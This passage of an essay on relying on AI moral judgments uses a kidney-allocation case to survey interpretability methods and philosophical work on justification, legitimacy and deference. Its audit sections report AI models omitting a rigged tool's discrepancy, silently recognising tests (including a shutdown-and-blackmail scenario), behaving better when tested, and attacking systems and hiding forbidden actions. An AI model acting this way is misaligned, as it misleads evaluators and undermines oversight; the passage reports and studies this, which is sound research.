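| Baseline's error | 0.159 | 0.165 |
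| Accuracy advantage of consistent chains, before steering | +1.3 points | +2.8 points |
| The same advantage, after steering | −0.2 points | +4.0 points |

The probes beat the baseline by 22.2 percent in Llama and 16.8 percent in Qwen on scenarios they had not been trained on. The information was spread across layers, with 26 of Llama's and 14 of Qwen's almost as readable as that model's best layer.

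The labels in these experiments described text that the model had just written, and the probes read the activations at the end of that text. A probe could succeed by detecting that a step discussed consequences, which anyone could learn by reading the step. The results therefore show that activations carry the ethical content of the model's own words, but they don't reveal an unstated reason or show that any framework decided the verdict.

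The steering experiment was meant to test influence. Huang and colleagues computed the difference in activations between chains that kept to one framework and chains that switched, then added that difference to the models' activations as they generated their reasoning. As the table shows, the accuracy advantage of consistent chains grew in Qwen and vanished in Llama. Only the steered models were compressed, so compression may explain part of the change. The researchers say the effect is not evidence of better reasoning.

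They also estimated that the best layers for reducing the switching would be layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the most readable layers. The estimate is rough because they altered stored activations without letting the models continue from them. Still, it does not support the assumption that researchers can change a consideration's effect in the same place they can read it.

A smaller experiment tested how easily persuasion changed the models' judgments. It succeeded in 88.3 percent of attempts on chains that switched frameworks, compared with 68.3 percent on consistent chains. Appeals to authority worked almost every time on both. If the hospital's model behaved like this, the committee could not treat the model's agreement with a senior surgeon as independent support.

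### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. They would not train one for the order of the patients on the form unless they already suspected that order mattered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead produces open-ended descriptions of a model's activations.

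The researchers take the activations, *h*, from one layer of the model under study at a single fragment of text. They give these numbers to another model, the *verbalizer*, in place of a word in its prompt, and the verbalizer writes a short description, *z*. A further model, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training then reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations:

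L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

*R(z)* is the reconstructor's output, and *E* is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns to rebuild the numbers more accurately from a given description. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that make rebuilding easier. A description that omits something important should produce a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative text.

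Both models begin as copies of the model under study. A fresh copy produces nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so the researchers first train the pair on summaries of ordinary text. After full training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, on a scale where always guessing the average scores zero and a perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent.

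### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers but does not check whether the description is true. In principle, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which a remark about the weather meant "high-status patient". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was evidently relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

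False details in the descriptions are a more immediate problem. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. A wrong detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it conveys the right subject. Removing true claims from descriptions damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Reconstruction improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

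When a reconstruction captures 80 percent of the variation in a model's activations, the missing 20 percent may still be important. A small part of the activations could determine a close decision between two patients.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring fragments of text. They derived these rules from claims about the input, which they could check by reading it. If a description mentions that B runs a company and indicates that this position made B seem more deserving, the hospital can check only the first claim against the file.

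In one experiment, researchers edited a description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the references to rabbits to mice, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time. The hospital's researchers could similarly change "company director" to "cleaner" in a description and see whether the model still recommended B.

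### What the method revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions of its internal activity indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The training data independently confirmed the hypothesis that the descriptions had suggested.

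In another case, the auditors asked the model for a calculation whose correct result was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that earlier answer. A separate technique for tracing influence between features supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

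The same behavior could matter in the kidney case. A model that consults a database of transplant outcomes might still use its own estimate of B's extra years when the database gives a different figure, and the committee would wrongly believe that the recommendation was based on the data.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The audit also suggested that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to take it out of service and was having an affair. It did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

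Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined 16 evaluations. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated awareness of a test. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses counted as test-aware. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

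No one can directly observe how the model interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic. This makes the measure useful for comparing conditions, but a score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model recognised 20 percent of the tests. On the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

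This awareness can make a model look better than it is. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. A neat comparison of Patients A and B looks like a test, so a model might weigh the two carefully in the comparison but follow a cruder rule when it reads an ordinary hospital record.

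### From complete explanation to practical tools

The Google DeepMind team cites the Sonnet 4.5 result as an example of why its priorities have changed. Anthropic's researchers understood only a little of what was happening inside the model, yet they repaired an important test. Their best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did not perform better.

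The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and it gives several reasons for turning away from that goal. Its own progress and that of others had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left a significant part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that the gap would close. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures, and in hindsight it thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. It now recommends starting with simple methods and judging every method by whether it solves such tasks. It still regards complete explanation as one of several reasonable research goals.

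A serious objection to this change is that fundamental discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and few scientists could have predicted what theirs would be useful for. If every project has to show practical results soon, the field may never learn enough to explain a verdict fully. Some researchers are still pursuing that aim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work from the company Goodfire, which found that discarding the weakest 92 percent of certain neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. That would leave far less activity to explain, though according to the post, no one knows whether such techniques work on models whose designs leading companies keep secret.

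Anthropic's change of direction, which Lindsey announced on December 3, 2026, had more to do with urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less reasoning to monitor. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, the company needed to find out what had led to the models' decisions.

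The Jacobian lens is a technique for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It estimates how small changes in activations affect what the model does later. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

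Anthropic already monitors its models' activations, but Lindsey says the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The hospital could use such a monitor to flag recommendations in which a patient's social status seemed to play a part, and then test those cases by changing the files. But it could not assume a recommendation was fair just because the monitor had not flagged it.

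## What reasons are owed to the people affected?

Suppose the hospital's model correctly judges that Patient B should get the kidney. Patient A still goes home without a transplant and may die waiting for one. The model being right doesn't settle what A may demand from the hospital. A might want to know that someone took the case seriously, why B's claim was stronger, or what would improve A's chances when another kidney arrives. A might also want to hear the decision from a person who takes responsibility for it. A readable model would help much more with some of these demands than with others.

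### Duties of consideration

Many scholars object to using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions, but they disagree about why it is wrong. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about, such as loan applicants or prisoners seeking parole. Relying on an automated system sometimes violates these duties. They treat such a violation as a weighty reason against using an opaque system, so stronger reasons could still justify using one.

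Some of the duties concern evidence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. The hospital would ignore evidence if A's file mentioned a dependent and the model disregarded it. It would use inadmissible evidence if the model inferred A's religion from A's name and used it in the ranking. Either could happen even when the recommendation is correct, and a hospital that can't see what the model relied on may not know that it has failed A.

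Other duties are practical. They concern how a decision-maker gets from the evidence to a decision. If the hospital unknowingly used one of the DeepSeek models that always favoured the younger patient, age would decide every case, and nobody at the hospital would have asked whether age should decide A's case.

The hospital owes these duties to each patient, so it can wrong A even when it chooses the right person to get the kidney. A teacher who grades an essay without reading it wrongs the student in a similar way, even if the grade happens to be right.

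Grant and colleagues use their account to answer several common challenges to the moral case for transparency. One is the *definition problem*, which is that anyone who demands transparency has to say which kind matters. "Transparent" could mean that experts can inspect a model's code, that they know which facts affect its output, or that an ordinary person can follow its reasoning. Duties of consideration suggest that the hospital needs whatever knowledge it takes to consider A properly. It needs to know whether religion affected the ranking, but not what every number in the model means.

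Another is the *double standard problem*. People can't fully explain their own judgments either, and we don't require surgeons to show how their brains reached a decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Duties of consideration need not involve a double standard, because they apply to human decision-makers too. A surgeon who disregarded A's dependent, or was swayed by A's religion, would violate these duties.

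Some philosophers think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) describes two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, denies that algorithms and people are equally opaque. People who give a reason for a decision often try to live up to it afterwards. If a surgeon tells A that the committee decides by years gained, the surgeon will feel some pressure to apply the same standard next month. A model's explanation may create no such commitment. GPT-5.2, for example, broke its stated principle when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders in a dilemma. People break their stated principles too, so the difference is one of degree.

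### Justification instead of explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue instead that the right that matters to people like Patient A is the right to a justification, not an explanation.

The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is what moves someone to act. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. For example, John fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test explains why he donated, so it is his motivating reason. It doesn't justify donating, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

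Babic and colleagues then imagine Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. LIME, a popular explanation method, would build a simple model that imitates the algorithm for cases close to Tom's, and report which factors mattered in the simple model. The simple model can't match the algorithm in every case, so another patient would get a different one. Babic and colleagues conclude that Tom would receive neither kind of reason, because the simple model didn't determine his place in the queue and the method that built it doesn't reliably track moral considerations.

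This is a good objection to methods like LIME, but Babic and colleagues' broader claim that motivating reasons are inaccessible in complex models is too strong. Experiments that change a model's activations can reveal some of what caused an answer, though rarely all of it.

They want the justification to be a moral argument. The hospital would consider how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years he would gain compared with other patients. It might also refuse to consider race or religion, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues want people to do this reasoning because a model trained on public opinion can learn what most people believe but not whether they are right. They point out that slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

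Babic and colleagues illustrate an unjustifiable result with a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. A random draw could have produced this order, and someone might defend the draw as a neutral procedure. Babic and colleagues think a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

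They don't think every automated decision calls for a justification. Nobody needs one for each trade a financial algorithm makes. The case for giving one is strongest when decisions distribute scarce resources or have severe consequences. For decisions between these extremes, people might receive a justification only if they ask. Giving reasons lets others challenge them, which limits the power of whoever decides. It can also make society think about its criteria. Giving a reason to a patient who loses out acknowledges that the loss matters, even if it changes nothing else.

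Defenders of a stronger version of this view hold that a justifiable system doesn't need to be transparent at all. Models often rely on stand-ins for what matters morally, such as expected spending on health care in place of medical need. If A learned that the model had used expected spending, A still wouldn't know whether giving B the kidney was right. Someone would have to work out whether need is the proper criterion and how closely spending tracks it. Once someone has a sound argument for giving B the kidney, these defenders say, A gains nothing from learning how the model reached its decision.

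### A good reason that played no part

The hardest case for this view is a verdict that has a good justification but an irrelevant cause. Suppose the model recommended B only because B came second on the form, and the hospital tells A that it chose B because B would gain more years of life.

Babic and colleagues compare the review of such decisions with an appeal in the US federal courts. The appeals judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, not the trial judge's actual motives. The appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but this makes no legal difference. By analogy, A has no complaint about the order of the form as long as the reason about years is sound.

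They allow one sort of exception in a footnote, for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. But if only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, a well-argued ruling would stand despite the bribe. The bribe presumably matters because the judge would have ruled for whoever paid, or because the judge never really weighed the losing party's case. Both descriptions fit the hospital's model, which would have recommended A if A had come second, and whose result was never affected by A's circumstances. A bribe is also deliberate corruption, and nobody corrupted the model. The corruption explains why the judge deserves punishment, but the losing party would deserve a new hearing even if the judge went unpunished.

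Babic and colleagues could reply that their view applies to the process as well as the outcome. A process that picks whoever comes second on the form is little better than a lottery, and they reject lotteries for organs in ordinary circumstances. This is a good reply, but it depends on someone finding out that the order on the form helped cause the verdict. They use the example of an otherwise fair allocation rule that penalises patients who drive red sports cars to show that people can understand a rule perfectly and rightly distrust it. But here too, people can object to the penalty only because they know about it. If an opaque model applied it, the driver of a red sports car would get a lower place and a respectable justification that left out the car.

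The hospital could discover the problem without reading the model's computation, by swapping the two patients and running the model again. It could also compare the justifications in many cases, as defenders of the stronger view recommend, to see whether they cite years of life when that factor favours the second patient and dependents when that factor does. These checks protect patients as a group, but they do less for A if the hospital runs them months after B's operation.

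Defenders of the stronger view can also reply that what matters is the committee's reasoning, not the model's. If the members compare the two patients for themselves and find the extra years decisive, they have considered A and can honestly give A that reason. If they merely approve the recommendation, the extra years influenced neither their decision nor the model's recommendation. The hospital could still truthfully say that the years count in favour of B, but not that B received the kidney *because* of them. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification is worse to the extent that it misleads, so on their own account the hospital has to distinguish these two statements.

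### Reasons that A can act on

A justification can be sound and honest and still leave A not knowing what to do next. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opacity can undermine people's autonomy by hiding how they could affect an algorithm's results. Suppose the model ranks patients lower for missing clinic appointments, and A missed two because of a work schedule A could have changed. A would not learn this from being told that B would gain more years. According to the paper, this problem can remain after other worries about opaque algorithms have been resolved, and solving it requires some transparency.

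A defender of justifiability could answer that A should plan around what would persuade the committee, since the committee makes the decision. Many facts that affect a model, such as age, are beyond A's control anyway. This answer works if the committee exercises its own judgment, but if the committee nearly always follows the model, A needs to know what affects the model.

### Decisions that need a person

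Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in some cases, letting a machine decide would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed with the result. The argument concerns decisions about fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, in which the decision-maker already owes a duty of care, as doctors do to their patients, judges to defendants and victims, and citizens to one another.

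Susienka starts from *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. When a decision affects someone this seriously, respect requires a person to *bear the moral weight* of it, which means appreciating what is at stake for this particular human life, making the decision and taking ownership of it. Shared vulnerability helps make this possible. A surgeon who refuses A a kidney could also fall ill and depend on a stranger's judgment. The participant in the kidney interviews who expected to sleep badly after choosing gives some idea of what bearing the weight involves.

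Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also harms the people who would otherwise make them, because they get less practice at moral judgment and lose some of their sense of responsibility for their society.

Susienka's objection is different from the more familiar worry that no one will be accountable when an AI system makes a mistake. The hospital could address that worry by naming an official who answers for errors. The objection would still apply if there were no errors, because no one would have taken responsibility for deciding A's fate.

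If Susienka is right, transparency would not be enough in these cases. If A could read every step of the model's reasoning and agreed with all of it, A would have an excellent explanation and perhaps an excellent justification, but no person would have made the decision. A person's signature might not be enough either, because a committee member who approves a hundred recommendations in an afternoon has probably not borne the weight of any of them. Susienka notes that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, has frequently been used on its own, although it was not meant to be.

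The most serious objection is that if the model chose better than the committee, some other patients would die because the hospital insisted on a human decision, and respect for A would do little for them. Susienka doubts that AI systems can be as objective as their supporters hope, since people choose the training data and decide which errors are acceptable. But these doubts don't answer the objection, because Susienka's argument is supposed to hold even for an accurate and unbiased system. Someone who accepts the argument must either accept that dignity is sometimes worth a worse result or show that people can take responsibility for the decision while still making good use of the model.

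It is also unclear how much individual attention respect requires. People could take responsibility for a fixed scoring formula when they adopt it, without any of them ever thinking about A in particular. Susienka's emphasis on the particular person suggests that this would fall short, at least sometimes. But the conclusion is only that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

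### A readable rule that people can reject

Suppose the hospital replaces its language model with a published formula that always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life. A can understand the formula and check the arithmetic, and a respectable moral theory supports it. A still has good grounds for objecting, because the formula ignores A's dependent and A's longer wait, and it will usually count against older people and those with other serious illnesses.

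Better information would not end the disagreement. The people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed had the same facts and still chose differently. When reasonable people disagree like this, a readable moral theory lets those who lose see exactly which judgment went against them, but it doesn't show why they should accept that judgment.

Political philosophers distinguish whether a decision is right from whether it is *legitimate*, meaning that those who made it had the right to impose it on people who disagree. Someone can think a tax is unfair and still accept that parliament was entitled to introduce it. Conversely, a company could have the best available theory of fair allocation and still have no right to impose it on a hospital's patients.

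*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains why consent is a weak basis for the legitimacy of automated decisions. People can give informed consent only if they know what they are agreeing to, and they often don't know how a system works or even when an institution is using it. Greater transparency could help with that, but people often can't reasonably refuse, for example when the region's only transplant programme uses the system. The paper adds that if legitimacy rested on consent, economically and socially marginalised people would be more likely to face illegitimate systems.

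Justifiability doesn't settle the matter either. For Babic and colleagues, whether Tom's place is justifiable depends on whether it fits society's moral commitments. They also deny that a majority can make something right by believing it, and they leave open how to balance competing moral theories. Their approach can rule out the racially divided queue, but it gives much less guidance on A and B, because most societies care about years of life, dependents and time spent waiting.

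When good arguments support both patients, the rule's legitimacy has to depend partly on how people chose it. A has more reason to accept losing under a rule that patients, doctors and the public helped write, that A can appeal against, and that a later vote could change. A commercial model has many of its developer's moral judgments built in, and even if the developer published all of them, A would have had no say in them.

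The problem grows if many hospitals use the same model, because the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested chose the less popular patient much less often than people did. Patients on the losing side of a moral disagreement would therefore sometimes get the kidney if human committees decided, but almost never if a single model did. Uniformity has some value, since a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which committee meets that day. But if the same people lose everywhere, they have a stronger claim to a say in the rule.

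## Can it be reasonable to rely on moral judgments that no one can follow?

Relying on a judgment that no one can follow can be reasonable if there is good evidence that its source is usually right. This evidence is hard to collect for moral judgments because people often disagree about which ones were right. Many philosophers also think that taking a moral answer on trust is worse than taking directions on trust, even when the answer is correct. The transplant committee faces both problems in addition to its obligations to Patient A.

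### Google Morals

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines Google Morals, a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps finds a restaurant. Someone who can't decide whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal can type in the question and learn what to do. Relying on Google Maps seems sensible, but relying on Google Morals seems wrong to many people, including Howell. Howell grants that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them, so the unease doesn't depend on doubting either.

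Philosophers call it *moral deference* when you adopt someone else's moral judgment because they made it, without understanding the reasons for it. Asking for advice need not involve deference. If a friend points out something you had overlooked and it convinces you, your belief rests on that consideration rather than on your friend's word.

Some kinds of deference trouble Howell more than others. If the committee accepts the model's estimate that Patient B would gain twenty years, it is deferring about a medical fact, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. It is somewhat more troubling if the members care about both years of life and dependents and let the model work out which should prevail. Howell compares this to asking a priest whether to lie to your parents about how well they raised you, when you value both honesty and honouring your parents. It is worse if the members don't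 know which of their values the model is applying, and worst if they adopt a value from the model that they never held. If the model is opaque, the committee may be unable to tell which kind of deference is involved. A recommendation of Patient B could rest on a survival estimate, on the members' own priorities or on a priority that none of them would accept.

The committee could also follow the recommendation without believing it, as someone with a poor sense of style might wear whichever shirt their spouse picks. Howell finds such deference harmless when choosing shirts, but plausibly not in moral matters.

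Young children still have to defer, and most people should in an emergency, as should anyone who would otherwise probably do something wrong. Howell claims only that, other things being equal, it would have been better to reach the same moral knowledge without deferring.

### Why a moral answer differs from a map

One possible explanation is that nobody can gain moral knowledge from another person's word. Howell finds few defenders of this view. If there are moral truths and someone reliably knows them, it is hard to see why that person couldn't pass them on.

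A more popular explanation is that it is harder to know whom to trust about morality. The stakes are high, advisers may want to manipulate us, and we can't easily check their expertise. Howell replies that we rightly defer to experts on the strength of the rivets in an aircraft wing, where the stakes are also high, and on climate change, where people have plenty of motives to mislead. Howell also imagines someone with amnesia who discovers that they used to believe abortion was wrong. Nobody is manipulating this person, and they may have no special reason to doubt their earlier judgment. It still seems odd for them to readopt the belief on that basis alone, though it wouldn't seem odd to relearn a spouse's name that way.

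Experts on morality disagree a lot, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet a person who had to look that up would worry us more than one who looked up a controversial moral question.

Other philosophers think the problem with deference is that it doesn't provide understanding. A committee that learns only that B should get the kidney may know the right answer without understanding why it is right. It couldn't apply the reason to the next two patients, or notice that the reason no longer held because B's condition had changed. Howell considers this kind of explanation more promising but incomplete. Most people who use a map don't understand why the city is laid out as it is, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

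Howell's own explanation therefore concerns the character of the person who defers. Needing to defer can be a sign of a shortcoming in their character, and deferring can also cause one. A driver who turns left only because of an app's directions lacks nothing important, but someone who avoids cruelty only because of an app's instructions seems to lack concern for the victim.

These last two explanations describe a loss to the committee more than to the patients. If the committee knew that the model chose better, it could hardly justify making worse decisions about kidneys for the sake of its members' moral understanding. But a hospital has to find out whether a source is reliable, which Howell can simply stipulate.

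### People are opaque too

A common defence of opaque models is that human judgment is no more transparent. If people often find their reasons only after reaching a verdict, surgeons may sincerely misreport why they chose one patient over another. Yet we rely on surgeons, judges, colleagues and friends. If people had to explain their own reasoning accurately before giving moral advice, few could give it.

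This argument refutes the view that reliance is reasonable only when the reasoning is fully transparent, but it doesn't show that a model deserves the same reliance as a surgeon. People have long experience of how other people go wrong, and they can often guess when tiredness or a grudge has affected a decision. They have much less experience of a system whose choice can flip when someone rewords the question, as happened with the leading models that Libert and colleagues tested. Institutions also check human judgment with second opinions, juries and appeals, partly because people are unreliable judges of their own motives.

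Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks AI should be compared with specialists rather than ordinary people. We expect an ordinary person who makes an important decision to explain it in a way that makes sense to most others, but we don't expect this of specialists. A doctor can explain a diagnosis only up to a point, because a patient would need something like the doctor's training to follow all of it. Families leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, even though they don't understand how the forecast was made. Ross considers such deference reasonable and ethically responsible, and thinks modern societies couldn't function without it.

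The same features that make experts useful also make them hard to follow. Ross sees a parallel with AI, which is most useful where it processes far more information than people can. The more we insist on understanding a system before using it in medicine or public safety, the less we can use it where it might do the most good. Ross argues that people mainly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they can establish this another way, they may be entitled to use an opaque system.

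### What experts have that a moral model lacks

A patient can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but other cardiologists can. They train and examine newcomers, and sometimes testify against colleagues. Ross acknowledges that with very complex models, there may be no one, even among the engineers, who understands how each piece of data contributed to a result. The comparison with experts is therefore weakest on the point that matters most, which is whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

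Many experts also build up records that outsiders can check, such as whether the hurricanes they forecast arrived. The hospital can learn over time whether its model predicts survival accurately, but no later event will show whether twenty years for B should have outweighed A's longer wait and responsibility for a dependent.

Howell discusses the dilemma this creates. To check an adviser's record on moral questions, you seem to need the correct answers already, but if you have them, you don't need to defer. Howell thinks there are ways out. If you are a good judge of some moral questions, you could confirm that the adviser does well on those and then defer on others. You could also take other people's word that the adviser is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. At the highest levels of science, only a handful of people can assess one another's records, and the rest of us still believe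 them.

The kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues show how the first of these methods can fail. A committee that trusted the models because they did well on the easy pairs would have been wrong to trust them on the harder ones, where several applied crude rules. Success on questions with agreed answers is evidence about other questions only if the same abilities produce both sets of answers, and the committee can't assume that with an opaque model. Relying on other people's word doesn't solve the problem, because someone must at some point have had a way to check.

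Howell's more general reply is that we rarely demand proof of reliability. We believe strangers who give us directions unless we have reason for doubt. But the hospital does have reason for doubt, because tests of other models have found faults. Those tests put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on the hospital's model, even though they don't prove that it has the same faults.

A model's mistakes can also spread much further than one expert's. If a hundred hospitals each have a committee with a one-in-ten chance of adopting some bad criterion, and their mistakes are independent, about ten hospitals will adopt it. Patients and doctors can then compare those ten with the other ninety. If every hospital instead uses the same model, with the same one-in-ten chance of error, the expected number is still ten, but either all hundred will adopt the criterion or none will. If all of them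 do, there is no better hospital whose example could make people suspicious. If millions of people consult a model, one error of this kind could recur in millions of cases.

Human committees aren't fully independent either, since their members share textbooks and prejudices. A developer can also correct a model's mistake everywhere at once, but only after someone notices it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries that we are less likely to notice an AI's mistakes than a person's, because AI's authority can be systemic and self-reinforcing, and its outputs lack the hesitation that shows us when a human expert is unsure.

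### Could a model become easier to inspect than an official?

Governments have long relied on reasoning that outsiders can't follow. Complex problems require expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to oversee them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces this problem in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. When the Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

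The law therefore requires agencies to keep records and give reasons. Judges can then check whether a decision was plausible, though seldom whether it was correct. The reasons can become unmanageable. Caputo cites a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 public comments, and its introductory explanation was 200 pages long.

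Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions easier to inspect. It could translate technical material, identify the assumptions on which a conclusion depends, and let judges or members of the public ask questions about an enormous record at little cost. He also suggests, while calling the idea more speculative, that advances in interpretability, in aligning AI with human intentions and in supervising it may eventually let people verify the substance of its reasoning in ways that are "impossible with human administrators".

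The hospital can already test its model in one way that it cannot test a surgeon. It can give the model the same file a thousand times and change one detail each time, whereas a surgeon would remember the earlier versions and notice the pattern. Reading the model's reasoning directly is harder, because current tools recover only part of what happens inside a model and its written reasoning may be growing less informative. Even a complete inspection could not establish that the model was right to give years of life more weight than dependents, though it could confirm that the model did so consistently.

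### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing the model's among them

If the hospital does gather good evidence that its model is reliable, it still has to decide what the committee should do with a recommendation. Lange compares two answers, using the term *artificial epistemic authority* for an AI system that is much better placed than its users to find the truth in some field.

On the view that Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that deferring to the system makes decisions more accurate. Suppose a committee has to make a series of choices between two patients. Each choice has a correct answer, which the model finds 90 percent of the time and the committee 70 percent, with independent mistakes. They will disagree in 34 percent of cases, and the model will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A committee that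 always follows the model is right 90 percent of the time, while one that overrules it in a random half of their disagreements is right only 80 percent of the time. To do better than the model, the committee would have to identify disagreements in which the model is probably wrong.

Lange thinks people can sometimes weigh an authority's verdict alongside their own reasons, and that replacing those reasons with the verdict would throw away what they know. An authority may have missed something that a less expert person noticed, but its impressive record encourages people to assume it has taken everything into account. People surrounded by the outputs of a faulty system may lose the means to recognise its faults. A doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to replace it.

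Lange prefers the *total evidence* view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that people add to their own. They should normally accept it, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or they have relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider. In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because a person who finds none of these problems simply defers.

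Lange has factual judgments in mind, such as reading medical scans. The two views have different consequences for Patients A and B. A committee that let the recommendation replace its own reasons would set aside A's dependent and longer wait, on the assumption that the model had already weighed them properly. If a nurse knew that the dependent was a disabled brother with no other carer, and the file didn't mention it, the committee would disregard this. On the total evidence view, the nurse's knowledge would be a reason to run the case again or overrule the model.

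The other three conditions also apply. A model's success at predicting survival is no evidence that it can judge how much survival should count, so the committee could accept the figure of twenty years and still decide for itself how much weight to give it. If swapping the order of the patients changed the recommendation, that would be evidence of error. On close moral questions, someone comparably reliable nearly always disagrees, as the kidney interviews showed. Lange's account therefore supports considerable deference about medical facts but very little about contested values.

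It also assumes that committee members will still be able to spot the exceptions. Lange hopes that looking for them will keep people's skills sharp. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, is more pessimistic. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Smith accepts that deferring to reliably better advice is often rational, but warns that many sound decisions to defer can add up to a loss of the abilities that human control requires. The danger is greater in institutions that demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. A surgeon who has to write a report after every disagreement with the model, but never after agreeing, has a good reason not to look for exceptions.

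### A system that reasons better about ethics than people do

So far the committee has had reason to doubt the model's moral judgment, but a future system might give committee members reason to doubt their own. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a machine far more intelligent than people could easily be better at ethics than they are.

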